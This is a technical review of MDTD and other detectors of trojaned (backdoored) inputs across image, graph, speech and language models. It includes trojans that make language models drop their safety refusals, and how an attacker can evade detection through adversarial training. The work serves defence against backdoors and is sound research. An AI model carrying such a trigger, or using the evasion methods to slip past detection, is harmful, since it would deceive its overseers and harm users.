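| CIFAR10, white square | 69.9 / 11.4 | 70.9 / 16.6 | 80.6 / 17.0 | 93.0 / 28.3 | 95.2 / 44.9 |
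| CIFAR10, near-invisible | 90.7 / 8.8 | 95.4 / 13.8 | 88.4 / 17.4 | 98.5 / 26.4 | 100 / 44.9 |
| GTSRB, blended picture | 91.9 / 36.2 | 78.9 / 13.4 | 91.5 / 34.4 | 94.1 / 39.0 | 59.0 / 9.1 |
| GTSRB, near-invisible | 65.3 / 24.6 | 66.1 / 15.4 | 6.7 / 12.4 | 84.9 / 34.2 | 95.3 / 9.1 |
| SVHN, coloured square | 100 / 45.2 | 100 / 16.0 | 99.9 / 30.0 | 99.4 / 41.2 | 100 / 0.2 |
| Flower102, white square | 4.7 / 17.0 | 4.4 / 13.2 | 35.1 / 13.2 | 31.8 / 1.2 | 100 / 100 |
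| Flower102, near-invisible | 25.5 / 11.2 | 58.9 / 13.0 | 1.3 / 18.2 | 66.0 / 1.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Flower102, coloured square | 99.5 / 12.8 | 100 / 14.2 | 99.5 / 14.6 | 78.8 / 0.4 | 100 / 100 |

IFGSM was the steadiest version, with false positive rates between 3.2% and 18.8% over all 30 cases. The highest rates were 45.2% for FGSM and 38.6% for HopSkipJump. Rajabi and colleagues set a target of 15% for their graph and audio tests but don't state one for images. If it was also 15%, the threshold failed badly for FGSM on traffic signs and house numbers. That gap is too large to be sampling error, but it could arise if a normal distribution fits the clean distances poorly.

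The detectors also operate at very different false positive rates, so a single score is a poor way to rank them. On CIFAR10 with the white square, HopSkipJump scores 0.82 and STRIP 0.81, but HopSkipJump's detection rate is 12 percentage points lower and its false positive rate is 11 points lower. Which is better depends on the user. A fairer comparison would set every detector to the same false positive rate. Rajabi and colleagues plot the curves needed for this comparison for MDTD but not for the other detectors.

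### Why MDTD missed some triggers

MDTD did worse than random guessing in four of its 90 measurements, meaning it was less likely to flag a trojaned image than a clean one. These were FGSM and IFGSM with the white square on flowers, and HopSkipJump with the near-invisible trigger on flowers and on traffic signs.

Rajabi and colleagues blame the white flowers in Flower102. The square may barely change a picture of a white flower, but this can't explain much. Such a square should also fail to produce the target class, yet the attack worked on 89.61% of images and IFGSM missed 95.6% of them. Alternatively, clean pictures of white flowers may partly set off the trojan, so that they lie far from a boundary and raise the threshold. This is possible, and easy to test by recalibrating without white flowers, but Rajabi and colleagues don't report doing so.

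The white square is also a weak spot on datasets without flowers. It was the trigger that IFGSM caught least often on four of the five datasets, and on traffic signs the near-invisible trigger took its place. In all five cases, the trigger that IFGSM caught least often was also the one with the lowest attack success rate. On flowers the whole ranking lines up:

| Trigger on Flower102 | Attack success rate | IFGSM true positive rate |
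|---|---|---|
| White square | 89.61% | 4.4% |
| Near-invisible | 97.16% | 58.9% |
| Blended picture | 99.12% | 82.6% |
| Coffee mug | 100% | 99.3% |
| Coloured square | 100% | 100% |
| Watermark | 100% | 100% |

The most likely explanation is that the model learned some triggers less firmly than others. If a trigger sometimes fails to move an image across the boundary, many of the images that do cross probably land just beyond it, where a distance test will miss them. The evidence is a pattern in 30 cases from one laboratory, not an experiment, but this explanation fits the geometry better than one based on petals.

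Some of the misses may be harmless. If the trigger fails and the model answers correctly, an alarm would be of little use, but the true positive rate as Rajabi and colleagues define it still counts its absence as a miss. *IDEA* (2026), a study of trojaned agents that operate a computer through its screen, avoids this by counting only the steps on which the agent does what the attacker wanted, which for one trigger were 858 out of 1,000. It also shows the trigger to a clean model, to check that a detector responds to the trojan and not just to an odd-looking picture. On flowers, though, the white square failed on only about a tenth of images, so most of the misses there were on images where the trigger had worked.

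HopSkipJump's failures need another explanation, because the gradient-based versions did much better on the same models. With the near-invisible trigger on traffic signs, FGSM and IFGSM caught about 65% of trojaned images and HopSkipJump caught 6.7%. The true distances were the same for all three, so the difference must come from their estimates. Perhaps HopSkipJump overestimated the distances of clean images and so set the threshold too high. Or perhaps it found nearby points outside the target class that the gradient attacks missed. In that case the trojaned images were close to a boundary, and FGSM and IFGSM caught them only because they overestimated their distances. The certified radii favour the second explanation, since this was the one case where the mean radius was smaller for trojaned images than for clean ones. Publishing the raw distances would settle the question, because the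 smallest estimate for any image is the closest to its true distance.

### The accuracy of the models

Most of these models were poor classifiers. CIFAR10 accuracy without a trojan was 82.57%, compared with 93.91% for a standard ResNet-18 in *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). On traffic signs, the accuracies were 88.57% and 96.99%, respectively. The CIFAR100 and flower models misclassified nearly half of their clean images.

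This may make detection look easier than it would be on a good model. A misclassified image often sits near a boundary, with the correct class just across it. If nearly half of the clean images are like that, typical clean distances are short and trojaned images stand out. A better classifier might place its clean images farther from the boundary, narrowing the gap between clean and trojaned distances. MDTD had its best results on CIFAR100, where this effect should be strong.

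But the flowers dataset had the lowest accuracy and the worst results, so accuracy alone can't explain the results. The datasets also differ in network design, number of classes and type of picture, and any of these could move the decision boundaries. Measuring correctly and incorrectly classified clean images separately would show how much classification errors affect detection, but Rajabi and colleagues give only the combined rates.

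### What the rates mean when triggers are rare

The tests used similar numbers of clean and trojaned images, but in use, nearly all inputs will be clean. Suppose one in 1,000 images carries a trigger, and the detector has IFGSM's rates on CIFAR10 with the near-invisible trigger, 95.4% true positives and 13.8% false positives. Out of a million images, 1,000 are trojaned and 999,000 are clean.

- Correct alarms: 0.954 × 1,000 = 954
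- False alarms: 0.138 × 999,000 = 137,862
- Share of alarms that are correct: 954 / 138,816 = 0.7%

Only about one alarm in 146 is real. An image that raises an alarm is 6.9 times as likely to be trojaned as a randomly chosen one, but trojaned images are so rare that nearly all alarms are still false. During a concentrated attack in which one input in ten is trojaned, 43% of alarms would be correct.

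If one in 1,000 images is trojaned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, with no loss of true positives, for half the alarms to be correct. MDTD's 500 calibration images are too few to set a threshold for that rate reliably, and a threshold that high would also miss more trojaned images.

Here too, which detector looks better depends on the choice of score. With the coloured square on flowers, IFGSM scores 0.92 and STRIP 0.88, but STRIP's false positive rate is 0.4%, against 14.2% for IFGSM. If one input in 1,000 were trojaned, 16% of STRIP's alarms would be correct, compared with 0.7% of IFGSM's. STRIP misses a fifth of the trojaned images, but many users would accept that to avoid rejecting one clean image in seven.

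The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. Stopping a car is more serious than asking a visitor to step in front of a camera again. Even with false alarms, rejecting inputs can compare well with other defences. In one TrojAI image test, Reese and colleagues found that it stopped attacks better than pruning the model's weights and reduced accuracy on clean images less.

### How newer detectors work

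Most newer detectors for single inputs also test how stable a prediction is, but they change the input or the model in predetermined ways instead of searching for the nearest decision boundary.

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes five brightened copies of an image by multiplying its pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capped at the maximum. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label, and a high share suggests a trojan. The method needs only predicted labels and no clean images, though a few from each class help to correct for classes that are naturally stable. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, point out two weaknesses of brightening. A white trigger can disappear as the picture around it turns white, and a clean image made up of only black and white pixels doesn't change, so it looks suspicious.

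*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, which applies 15 common kinds of damage to an image, each at up to five levels of severity. For each kind, TeCo records the lowest level that changes the label, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 numbers. With only five kinds of damage, a clean image might give 2, 3, 3, 2 and 3 (standard deviation 0.5), and a trojaned one 6, 6, 1, 6 and 2 (standard deviation 2.2).

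TeCo therefore relies on trojaned images being more robust to some kinds of damage than to others, rather than more robust overall. Liu and colleagues found that a trigger may survive some kinds of damage at any level but fail under others at very low levels. This is awkward for MDTD, because an image's distance from the decision boundary depends on the direction in which it is least robust. The finding does not contradict MDTD, however, because even mild damage can change an image by much more than the smallest adversarial perturbation does.

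IBD-PSC changes the model instead. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal features using learned parameters. Hou and colleagues multiply these parameters by 1.5 in the last few layers. They make five altered models, each with one more altered layer than the one before. The first has just enough altered layers to misclassify more than 60% of a small clean set. The score is the five models' average confidence in the label the unaltered model predicted, and a score above 0.9 raises an alarm. The user needs white-box access and about 100 clean images.

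*PSBD* (2024) uses dropout, which switches off neurons at random, and measures how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls on average over several runs. Confidence falls a lot for most clean inputs but little for trojaned ones. The right dropout rate depends on the trojan, which the user doesn't know, so the method includes a rule for choosing the rate.

A different family of detectors tracks an input through the network's layers. TED ("topological evolution dynamics") ranks clean images at every layer by how close their features are to the input's, and records the rank of the closest image from the predicted class. A clean frog is close to other frogs at every layer, but a trojaned bird that the model classifies as a frog is close to birds at first and to frogs only in later layers, so its sequence of ranks is unusual. In *TED-LaST*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) refine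 their earlier TED by learning a normal pattern for each predicted class and giving more weight to the layers that separate the classes clearly. They use 200 labelled clean images per class, or 2,000 for CIFAR10 and 8,600 for traffic signs.

TED++ needs far fewer clean images, and five per class were enough in its main tests. Le and colleagues noticed that a trojaned input can be far from every clean image and still have a frog as its nearest neighbour. They therefore measure the usual spacing between clean images of a class and give the worst possible rank to any input that is farther away than that.

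Some of these methods require much less computation than MDTD. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC each need six forward passes per input, including the original prediction, and TeCo needs at most 76. An FGSM search takes roughly 60 passes, while an accurate gradient-based search or HopSkipJump takes thousands.

### How the newer detectors score

These papers usually measure detection by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The table shows Le and colleagues' results on CIFAR10. The last two triggers work only on chosen source classes, and SSDT's pattern also changes from one input to the next.

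| Detector | White square | Blended picture | Slight warp | One source class (TaCT) | Varying pattern (SSDT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.641 | 0.739 | 0.456 | 0.460 | 0.492 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.964 | 0.688 | 0.725 | 0.600 | 0.497 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.834 | 0.485 |
| TED | 0.968 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.686 | 0.925 |
| TED++ | 0.994 | 0.921 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The detectors that test stability do well against a fixed trigger that works on every picture, but no better than chance when the trigger works only on some. All six triggers in the MDTD tests are of the first, easier kind. None warps the image, depends on the source class or varies between inputs, so MDTD's performance on those is unknown. MDTD relies on trojaned inputs being far from the decision boundary, and they may be closer to it when the trigger's effect depends on the rest of the picture.

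TED++ has the best average in these tests, but it is also the method Le and colleagues were proposing, and using five images per class put TED at a disadvantage. With 20 images per class, TED's average on traffic signs rose from 0.907 to 0.952. On a harder set of photographs in 200 classes, TED++ averaged 0.892 over four attacks.

A high average can also hide false alarms in one class. Hou and colleagues measured false positive rates separately for clean CIFAR10 images in the target class. SCALE-UP flagged 54% to 94% of these images, depending on the attack, compared with 19% to 29% of clean images in the other classes. IBD-PSC usually did far better, but with the warping trigger it flagged 69% of clean images in the target class. If a trojan enlarges the target class's region, a boundary-distance detector could have the same problem. An overall false positive rate would barely show it, because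 the target class makes up only a tenth of CIFAR10. Rajabi and colleagues don't break their rates down by class.

The balance of classes in the training data also matters. *RPP* (2026) reports that with the white square and equally common classes, IBD-PSC caught 99.4% of trojaned inputs at a false positive rate of 4.5%. When the imbalance between classes reached 200, it caught only 51.7%, and the false positive rate rose to 17.8%. IFGSM caught 70.9% at a false positive rate of 16.6% with the white square on CIFAR10. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that MDTD is well behind IBD-PSC on this trigger when the classes are balanced.

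For an ordinary square trigger on CIFAR10, Mo and colleagues report a usual F1 of 98.0% for TED-LaST, 97.3% for STRIP and 93.1% for TED. Because half of their test inputs were trojaned, TED-LaST's precision of 96.7% implies a false positive rate of about 3.4%. If only one input in 1,000 were trojaned, about 3% of its alarms would be correct. *TrojanDec* (2025), a detector for models that turn images into general-purpose features, has similar error rates on two widely used encoders, with 1.3% to 4.2% false positives and fewer than 1% of trojaned inputs missed. False alarms when trojaned inputs are rare are therefore a problem across the field, including for MDTD.

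Scores for the same detector also vary widely between laboratories. For STRIP against the white square on CIFAR10, Guo and colleagues report an AUC of 0.989, Hou and colleagues 0.931, and Le and colleagues 0.641, although all three used ResNet-family networks. For TeCo against a square trigger, Hou and colleagues report a usual F1 of 97.0%, while Mo and colleagues, who used a smaller network and poisoned only 1% of the training data, report 29.1%. Training details, trigger size and threshold can evidently affect scores more than the choice of detector does.

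MDTD's image results all come from its own authors, which is a serious gap. No other group appears to have published a test of it. Hou and colleagues, Mo and colleagues, and Le and colleagues all leave it out of their comparisons. *IDEA* adapts 13 detectors, but MDTD is not among them, and the most similar one is a score based on the margin rather than on distance.

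## Applying the test to graphs, audio and text

MDTD is meant for several kinds of input, and Rajabi and colleagues also tested it on graphs and recorded speech. With IFGSM, it caught at least 96% of trojaned graphs, but its perfect score on one dataset came from failed attacks rather than measured distances. On speech, it wrongly flagged about one in five clean recordings. They only propose a method for text, because the smallest possible change to a sentence is a whole word or character. Detectors for language models measure other kinds of stability, and some rely on the assumption that trojaned inputs are less stable than clean ones.

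### Graphs: changing features but not connections

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. Each node has a list of d numbers, called its features. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's features using those of its neighbours, then combines the features of all the nodes into one summary and uses it to classify the graph.

MDTD keeps the edges fixed and adds noise to the features. If G is the graph, with |V| nodes, and X is the table of their features, the distance is

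d(G, X) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(G, X + δ) ≠ f(G, X)

Here δ is a table of |V| × d real numbers, so FGSM and IFGSM work much as they do on pixels. Edges are different because each one is either present or absent. A distance that covered both features and edges would have to treat one changed edge as equal to some amount of feature noise, and there is no obvious way to choose that amount.

The attacker in these tests did change edges. In the Graph Trojan Attack, the trigger is a small group of connected nodes, and a separate network generates both its connections and its features. A trojaned image is never farther from a boundary than the size of its trigger, because removing the trigger restores the original class. That limit does not hold for graphs, because MDTD measures their distance by adding noise to the features, which cannot remove the trigger's edges. Changing the features alone may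 not be able to alter a trojaned graph's class.

Graph size also affects the measured distance. An FGSM step of ε changes all |V| × d numbers, so its L2 size is ε√(|V|d). If a graph of 10 nodes and one of 40 both change class at the same ε, the larger graph gets twice the distance, even though the model's confidence in its class is no higher. Images that are all the same size don't have this problem. For graphs, the user could divide each distance by √(|V|d) or calibrate separately on small and large graphs, but Rajabi and colleagues describe no such correction.

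The MDTD paper tested four graph datasets, using 100 to 500 clean graphs to set the threshold for a target false positive rate of 15%. AIDS contains 2,000 molecules classified by antiviral activity, and Toxicant contains 10,000 compounds classified as toxic or not. WinMal contains 1,361 graphs showing which functions call each other in Windows programs, some of which are malware. COLLAB contains 5,000 networks of scientific collaborators from three fields of physics. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for FGSM and the second is for IFGSM. Rates are percentages, and F1 is the paper's own version of that score.

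| Dataset | True positives | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 84.07 / 96.29 | 14.49 / 12.88 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| WinMal | 96 / 100 | 10.53 / 7.89 | 0.93 / 0.96 |
| Toxicant | 25.10 / 100 | 16.17 / 12.77 | 0.39 / 0.93 |
| COLLAB | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

The two WinMal false positive rates equal 4/38 and 3/38, so the test may have included only 38 clean graphs. If so, one method raised just one more false alarm than the other.

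The difference on Toxicant is far too large to be due to chance. Rajabi and colleagues attribute it to IFGSM's repeated steps. A better search would help if FGSM had overestimated the distances of clean graphs and so set the threshold too high. But IFGSM could also have flagged some trojaned graphs because it failed to find a small enough perturbation for them. FGSM passed three quarters of the trojaned graphs, so it presumably found a perturbation of ordinary size for each of those. Using the smaller of the two distance estimates for every graph, clean and trojaned, would show how many of the graphs IFGSM flagged would still be flagged.

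Rajabi and colleagues did not run any other detector on graphs, although they cite one based on an "explainability score". They also had no label-only version of their test for graphs, because the only black-box attack on graph models they knew of adds or removes nodes and edges, while their distance is defined on features.

### The perfect score on COLLAB

On COLLAB, the detector caught every trojaned graph and raised no false alarms, which gave it an F1 of 1. The reason, given by Asokraj, is that neither attack found any noise that changed the class of a trojaned graph, and the detector treated these failures as very large distances. The MDTD paper's own explanation only restates the score.

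As with any failed attack, the cause could be a large distance from the decision boundary, a vanishing gradient or a search that stopped too early. With graphs, the trigger may also have worked mainly through its edges, so that no feature noise could undo it.

The false positive rate is also odd, because a threshold meant to flag 15% of clean graphs flagged none with either attack. If the threshold had worked as intended, the chance of flagging none would be about 3 in 10,000, even with only 50 clean test graphs. A few very large distances in the calibration set could have raised the fitted threshold so far that only failed searches exceeded it.

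Researchers who build their own trojaned graphs can narrow down the cause by keeping the trigger's edges but restoring the original features of its nodes. If the class changes, the attack missed a feature perturbation that would have worked, and the size of that perturbation is an upper bound on the distance. If the class stays the same, it probably depends heavily on the edges. Researchers can also check for a vanishing gradient by running an attack whose loss is the difference between two class scores.

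The alarms can still be useful, since an attack that always fails on trojaned graphs and never fails on clean ones separates the two perfectly. But switching to a better attack could make the alarms disappear.

### Speech: a smaller advantage and more false alarms

For the audio test, Rajabi and colleagues used one-second recordings of ten spoken words, such as "yes", "stop" and "left", from the SpeechCommand dataset. Their classifier takes as input a mel-spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy a recording has in each frequency band at each moment.

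They planted two triggers. "Modified" replaces a short stretch of the recording with a fixed noise pattern, and "Blend" mixes the noise in at a strength α between 0.05 and 0.2. Within that stretch, the trojaned recording is

(1 − α) × original + α × noise

"Modified" means α = 1. The threshold comes from 500 clean recordings, again with a 15% target, and the test set contains 500 other clean recordings and 500 trojaned ones.

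| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | FGSM: false positives, F1 | IFGSM: false positives, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified | 94.43% | 99.95% | 20.4%, 0.81 | 22.4%, 0.80 |
| Blend | 93.31% | 99.93% | 20.4%, 0.81 | 20.4%, 0.81 |

Rajabi and colleagues describe these false positive rates as low, but the rates are well above the target. A rate of 20.4% means that 102 of the 500 clean recordings raised an alarm, when the target was about 75. The researchers don't report the true positive rates, but their definition of the F1 score implies rates of about 82% in all four cases. If one recording in 1,000 carried a trigger, about one alarm in 250 would be correct.

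Repeating the gradient step improved results on graphs but not on audio. For the same noise pattern, "Blend" changes a recording only 5% to 20% as much as "Modified" does, so the upper limit on a trojaned recording's distance from a boundary is much lower. Yet the detector scores almost the same on both, so trigger size does not seem to be what limits its performance.

These speech models were also much more accurate than the image models. If a model's mistakes on clean inputs make detection look easier, we would expect a weaker result here, but a single audio dataset can't establish this.

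A small change to a recording can mean noise in the waveform or noise in the spectrogram, and the MDTD paper does not specify which. In the waveform, distance depends on volume. Suppose the model ignores volume, so that f(cx) = f(x) for any positive c. Then

d(cx) = c · d(x)

A recording played twice as loud is twice as far from the boundary, so clean recordings of loud speakers would raise alarms. Setting all recordings to the same volume first avoids this. Neighbouring entries in a spectrogram usually come from overlapping stretches of sound, so changing one entry alone may produce a spectrogram that no real recording could have.

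### Why words have no direct equivalent

Words can only be inserted, deleted or replaced, whereas a pixel's brightness can change slightly. The most natural distance between two texts is therefore a whole number, such as the count of these word edits.

By that distance, an input with the simplest kind of trigger can be closer to a decision boundary than a clean input, the reverse of MDTD's premise. Suppose an attacker adds the meaningless word "cf" to a negative film review, and the model then classifies it as positive. Deleting "cf" restores the original review and its negative classification, so the trojaned review is one edit from a boundary, the smallest distance possible. A clean review in which several phrases express the same opinion may need more edits.

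The model's answer on the same trojaned review is very stable under random edits. If a tester replaces 10% of the words at random, "cf" survives nine times out of ten and the model keeps its answer. Random and well-chosen changes also differ in their effect on images, but the difference is smaller, and in text a well-chosen change can be a single word. A text detector can flag a review because its label is unusually stable under random edits, which suggests a large distance from the boundary, or because removing one word changes the label, which suggests a small distance.

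Language models convert words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a user with white-box access could add adversarial noise to them. This would give a true boundary distance, but the noisy embeddings would lie between words, where no text can produce them. Rajabi and colleagues report no such experiment.

The proposal for text concerns models that summarise articles, where a trigger might make a summary more positive or negative than it should be. It suggests using adversarial methods to find how many words must be removed to change the summary's ROUGE score the most, and setting a threshold on that number. ROUGE measures how closely a summary matches one written by a person. An incoming article has no such reference, so the user would presumably compare the summary produced after each removal with the model's first one. The proposal also doesn't specify which side of the threshold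 should raise an alarm, though with a one-word trigger it would have to be the low side. It leaves the method as an open problem.

### Adding a word or mutating the model

The detector closest to a boundary test for text classifiers is *RAP*, or "robustness-aware perturbation" (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021). It applies a fixed perturbation and measures its effect on the classifier, whereas MDTD measures the perturbation needed to change the predicted class.

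The user chooses a rare word r and adjusts only its embedding, leaving the rest of the model alone. The aim is for r to lower the model's confidence in clean inputs by a moderate amount when placed at the front of the text. Let Δ(x) be the fall in the predicted class's probability when r is added to x. The user adjusts the embedding to minimise the average over clean inputs of

λ · max(0, c_low − Δ(x)) + max(0, Δ(x) − c_up)

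The first term penalises a fall smaller than c_low, for instance 0.1. The second penalises a fall larger than c_up, because a very strong perturbation might overcome the trigger too. In use, the model classifies each input with and without r, and the detector raises an alarm if r lowers the probability by less than a threshold set from clean inputs. The user must either name in advance the class an attacker would target, such as "not spam", or repeat the procedure for every class.

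Yang and colleagues tested RAP on BERT, a widely used text model, with three datasets of reviews and two of toxic comments. The triggers were rare words and fixed sentences. The team set the threshold to flag 1% of clean inputs. On reviews, RAP missed at most 1.35% of trojaned inputs, while a text version of STRIP missed between 1.1% and 48%. STRIP sometimes deletes the trigger because it replaces some of the words in each input, whereas RAP only adds a word. RAP did worst on one of the toxic-comment datasets, where it missed 9.67% of trojaned inputs.

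RAP's score also depends on the model's initial confidence. Suppose r lowers the margin of a trojaned review from 12 to 8 and that of a clean review from 2 to 1. With two classes, the trojaned review's probability falls by about 0.0003 and the clean review's by 0.15. The trojaned review looks far more stable, although its margin fell four times as much. The score may still be fine for detection, but it reflects confidence as much as robustness.

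Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *BDMMT*, disturb the model instead of the text. The user first makes three retrained versions of the suspect model, planting a character-level trigger in one, a word-level trigger in another and a sentence-level trigger in the third. The user then makes 100 altered copies of each version by changing a small share of its neurons, for example by swapping pairs of them or inverting their outputs. For every input, the detector records how much each copy changes the predicted probability. A small neural network, trained on the user's own trojaned and clean examples, then uses each list of 100 numbers to classify the input as trojaned or clean.

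The triggers in this study were harder to notice than those in the RAP tests. They were look-alike characters, a natural sentence containing three chosen common words, and sentences generated by a language model. The table gives detection and false positive rates as percentages for two sets of reviews (IMDB and Yelp) and one set of news stories (AG News).

| Trigger and detector | IMDB | Yelp | AG News |
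|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, RAP | 0.00 / 5.43 | 0.07 / 5.00 | 99.93 / 5.04 |
| Characters, BDMMT | 100 / 2.83 | 100 / 2.05 | 100 / 17.70 |
| Common words, RAP | 5.55 / 5.55 | 5.00 / 5.00 | 5.02 / 5.02 |
| Common words, BDMMT | 89.37 / 4.25 | 93.35 / 4.55 | 91.95 / 9.67 |
| Generated sentences, RAP | 3.33 / 5.43 | 3.25 / 5.00 | 5.04 / 5.04 |
| Generated sentences, BDMMT | 96.63 / 1.83 | 98.01 / 3.65 | 100 / 6.52 |

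RAP did no better than chance in eight of the nine cases. Some of these figures need checking, because two rates measured on different inputs should rarely agree to two decimals, and here they agree four times. But the general result is plausible, since RAP depends on the trigger overriding the rest of the text, and a trigger made of several ordinary words may override it less strongly than a rare word would.

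BDMMT's reported figures favour it in two ways. Wei and colleagues counted only trojaned inputs that succeeded and clean inputs that the model classified correctly. They also planted triggers of the same general type as the attacker's, which a real user would have to guess. When the attacker's trigger was one writing style and the user's was another, detection fell as low as 48%, for song-lyric style on a hate-speech dataset. The method also needs about 300 predictions per input and the ability to retrain the model, which the MDTD user lacks.

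### Language models that write their answers

The boundary-distance test does not apply directly to models that generate text. A classifier has a short list of possible answers, and its boundary is where the answer changes from one to another. A language model chooses each word from a vocabulary of many thousands, and almost any change to the prompt alters some word of the reply. If every altered reply counted as a new class, all prompts would lie next to a boundary. The user of the test first has to decide which replies count as the same, and that choice depends on what the attacker wants.

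In *Probe before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) study trojans that disable a model's safety training, so that it obeys harmful requests containing the trigger. They treat the model's output as a choice between refusing and not refusing, because refusals look much alike while harmful replies vary with the request.

The BEAT detector needs only the text of a model's replies. It uses a fixed harmful request, called the probe, that the model reliably refuses. The user samples ten replies to the probe alone, then ten to the probe followed by the incoming prompt, keeping only the first ten words of each. Another model converts the replies into vectors. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of vectors, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. A large distance raises an alarm, because the incoming prompt has stopped the model from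 refusing the probe.

Yi and colleagues tested eight trojan attacks, three of them on several models, including GPT-3.5-turbo. BEAT's average AUC was 0.996, and it caught every trojaned prompt at a 5% false positive rate. They compared it with two other detectors, one that deletes words one at a time and one that paraphrases the prompt. Both raise an alarm if the reply changes a lot. At the same false positive rate, their average detection rates ranged from 20% to 76% across the groups of tests. All three detectors did worse on a trigger based on sentence structure. BEAT's AUC fell to 0.937, or 0.965 with three probes, while word deletion scored 0.446, which is worse than guessing.

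BEAT is a stability test with the roles reversed, since the probe is the input and the incoming prompt is the perturbation. It detects a trojaned prompt by how much the prompt changes the reply to the probe. The method should work only for trojans that affect refusals, because a trojan that inserts an advertisement or a faulty line of code could leave that reply unchanged. The test sets had only about 100 prompts of each kind, too few to show how BEAT would perform at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

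The search for a single influential word works much better in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, blank out each token of a prompt in turn (a token is a word or part of one) and measure how much the predicted answer changes. Influence alone would flag many innocent words, such as the name of the city in a question about its weather. Their detector, UNMASK, therefore multiplies influence by a measure of how poorly the token fits its surroundings:

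m / (m + c)

Here c is the probability the model assigns to the token given the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability it assigns when the whole prompt is blank. Suppose two tokens have the same influence and the same m, 0.01. If the context makes the first token likely, with c = 0.5, its weight is 0.02. If the second is out of place, with c = 0.001, its weight is 0.91. The prompt's score is the highest product of influence and weight among its tokens.

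Across 40 combinations of attack, model and other settings, UNMASK detected 99.3% of trojaned prompts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 54.8% for the best detector adapted from other models. It also identified the trigger token more than 99% of the time. These results fit a distance measured in edits, since a single edit to a prompt with a one-word trigger can change the answer. Unlike MDTD, which flags the inputs whose outputs are hardest to change, UNMASK flags those whose outputs change most.

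A trigger can also be a meaning rather than a particular word. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained to misbehave when the prompt contains an instruction about ducks. Reworded instructions still set off the behaviour, though less strongly the further their meaning was from the original. A detector that relies on paraphrasing to break the trigger would measure only a gradual weakening, and deleting one word might have very little effect.

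Some detectors don't use perturbation. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that trojaned models produce each word of the attacker's chosen text with unusually high and steady confidence. Their detector measures this confidence over a sliding window as the model writes, which adds almost no delay. This is closer to measuring a margin than a distance. It also relies on the attacker wanting a fixed text, which doesn't hold for the trojans that BEAT targets, because their replies depend on the request.

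## Testing against an attacker who changes the distances

An attacker who knows how MDTD works and controls the training can try to defeat it by moving clean inputs away from the decision boundary or by moving trojaned inputs towards it. Rajabi and colleagues tested one method of each kind and concluded that evading the detector ruins either the model's accuracy or the attack. Some of their results contradict this. In one test, the detector missed about nine in ten trojaned images on a model that kept 80% accuracy and 71% attack success. They also did not test the intermediate settings, where the attacker would probably lose the least.

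### Adversarial training of the clean inputs

Adversarial training makes a model's predictions harder to change. For each clean image, the attacker searches for the noise δ that most increases the model's loss, with no pixel value changing by more than ε, and trains the model to give the correct label anyway. The trojaned images go into the training set without this noise, labelled as the target class. The attacker therefore minimises the sum of two terms:

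- over clean images: max L(f(x + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in L-infinity
- over trojaned images: L(f(x + t), target class)

If the attacker succeeds, most clean images end up at an L-infinity distance of at least ε from the boundary. The alarm threshold rises with the clean distances, so trojaned images no longer stand out.

Rajabi and colleagues did this on CIFAR10 with ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They tested only the IFGSM version of MDTD. Asokraj lists the results beside those for ordinary trojaned models. Each table cell gives clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent, then the MDTD paper's version of F1.

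| Trigger | No adversarial training | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 81.18 / 97.4 / 0.77 | 79.23 / 96.03 / 0.79 | 36.35 / 53.74 / 0.53 |
| Blended picture | 81.11 / 99.95 / 0.91 | 80.19 / 99.88 / 0.74 | 40.25 / 86.88 / 0.42 |
| Coffee mug | 81.52 / 99.99 / 0.92 | 80 / 100 / 0.93 | 40.32 / 100 / 0.85 |
| Coloured square | 81.69 / 100 / 0.93 | 80.06 / 100 / 0.91 | 33.62 / 100 / 0.82 |
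| Watermark | 81.63 / 100 / 0.91 | 79.81 / 100 / 0.90 | 26.51 / 100 / 0.68 |
| Near-invisible | 81.46 / 99.95 / 0.91 | 80.47 / 99.98 / 0.81 | 35.28 / 51.90 / 0.58 |

At ε = 0.1, accuracy falls to between 27% and 40%, which supports the argument that evasion ruins the model. At ε = 0.01, accuracy falls by at most two points, but the detector's F1 drops from 0.91 to 0.74 for the blended picture and from 0.91 to 0.81 for the near-invisible trigger. Asokraj's claim that small values of ε do not impair the detector is therefore true for only four of the six triggers. The drop to 0.74 is too large to be sampling error in the test images, but it could partly reflect differences between training runs, since the results seem to come from one model per setting.

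The MDTD paper gives no true or false positive rates for these models. If the false positive rate for the blended picture stayed at 13.6%, an F1 of 0.74 means the true positive rate fell from 97% to about 65%. If the true positive rate stayed at 97%, the false positive rate must have risen to about 40%. A user could notice the extra false alarms by testing some clean images, but would have no way to notice the missed trojans.

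Rajabi and colleagues introduce the experiment with a scenario in which the attacker swaps the model after the user has set the threshold, so that clean inputs raise false alarms. They don't state whether they kept the old threshold in the test. The coffee mug result at ε = 0.1, an F1 of 0.85, suggests that they set a new one or that the training barely moved the clean images. That F1 is impossible with a false positive rate above 26%, but the old threshold should flag most clean images if the training moved them far from the boundary.

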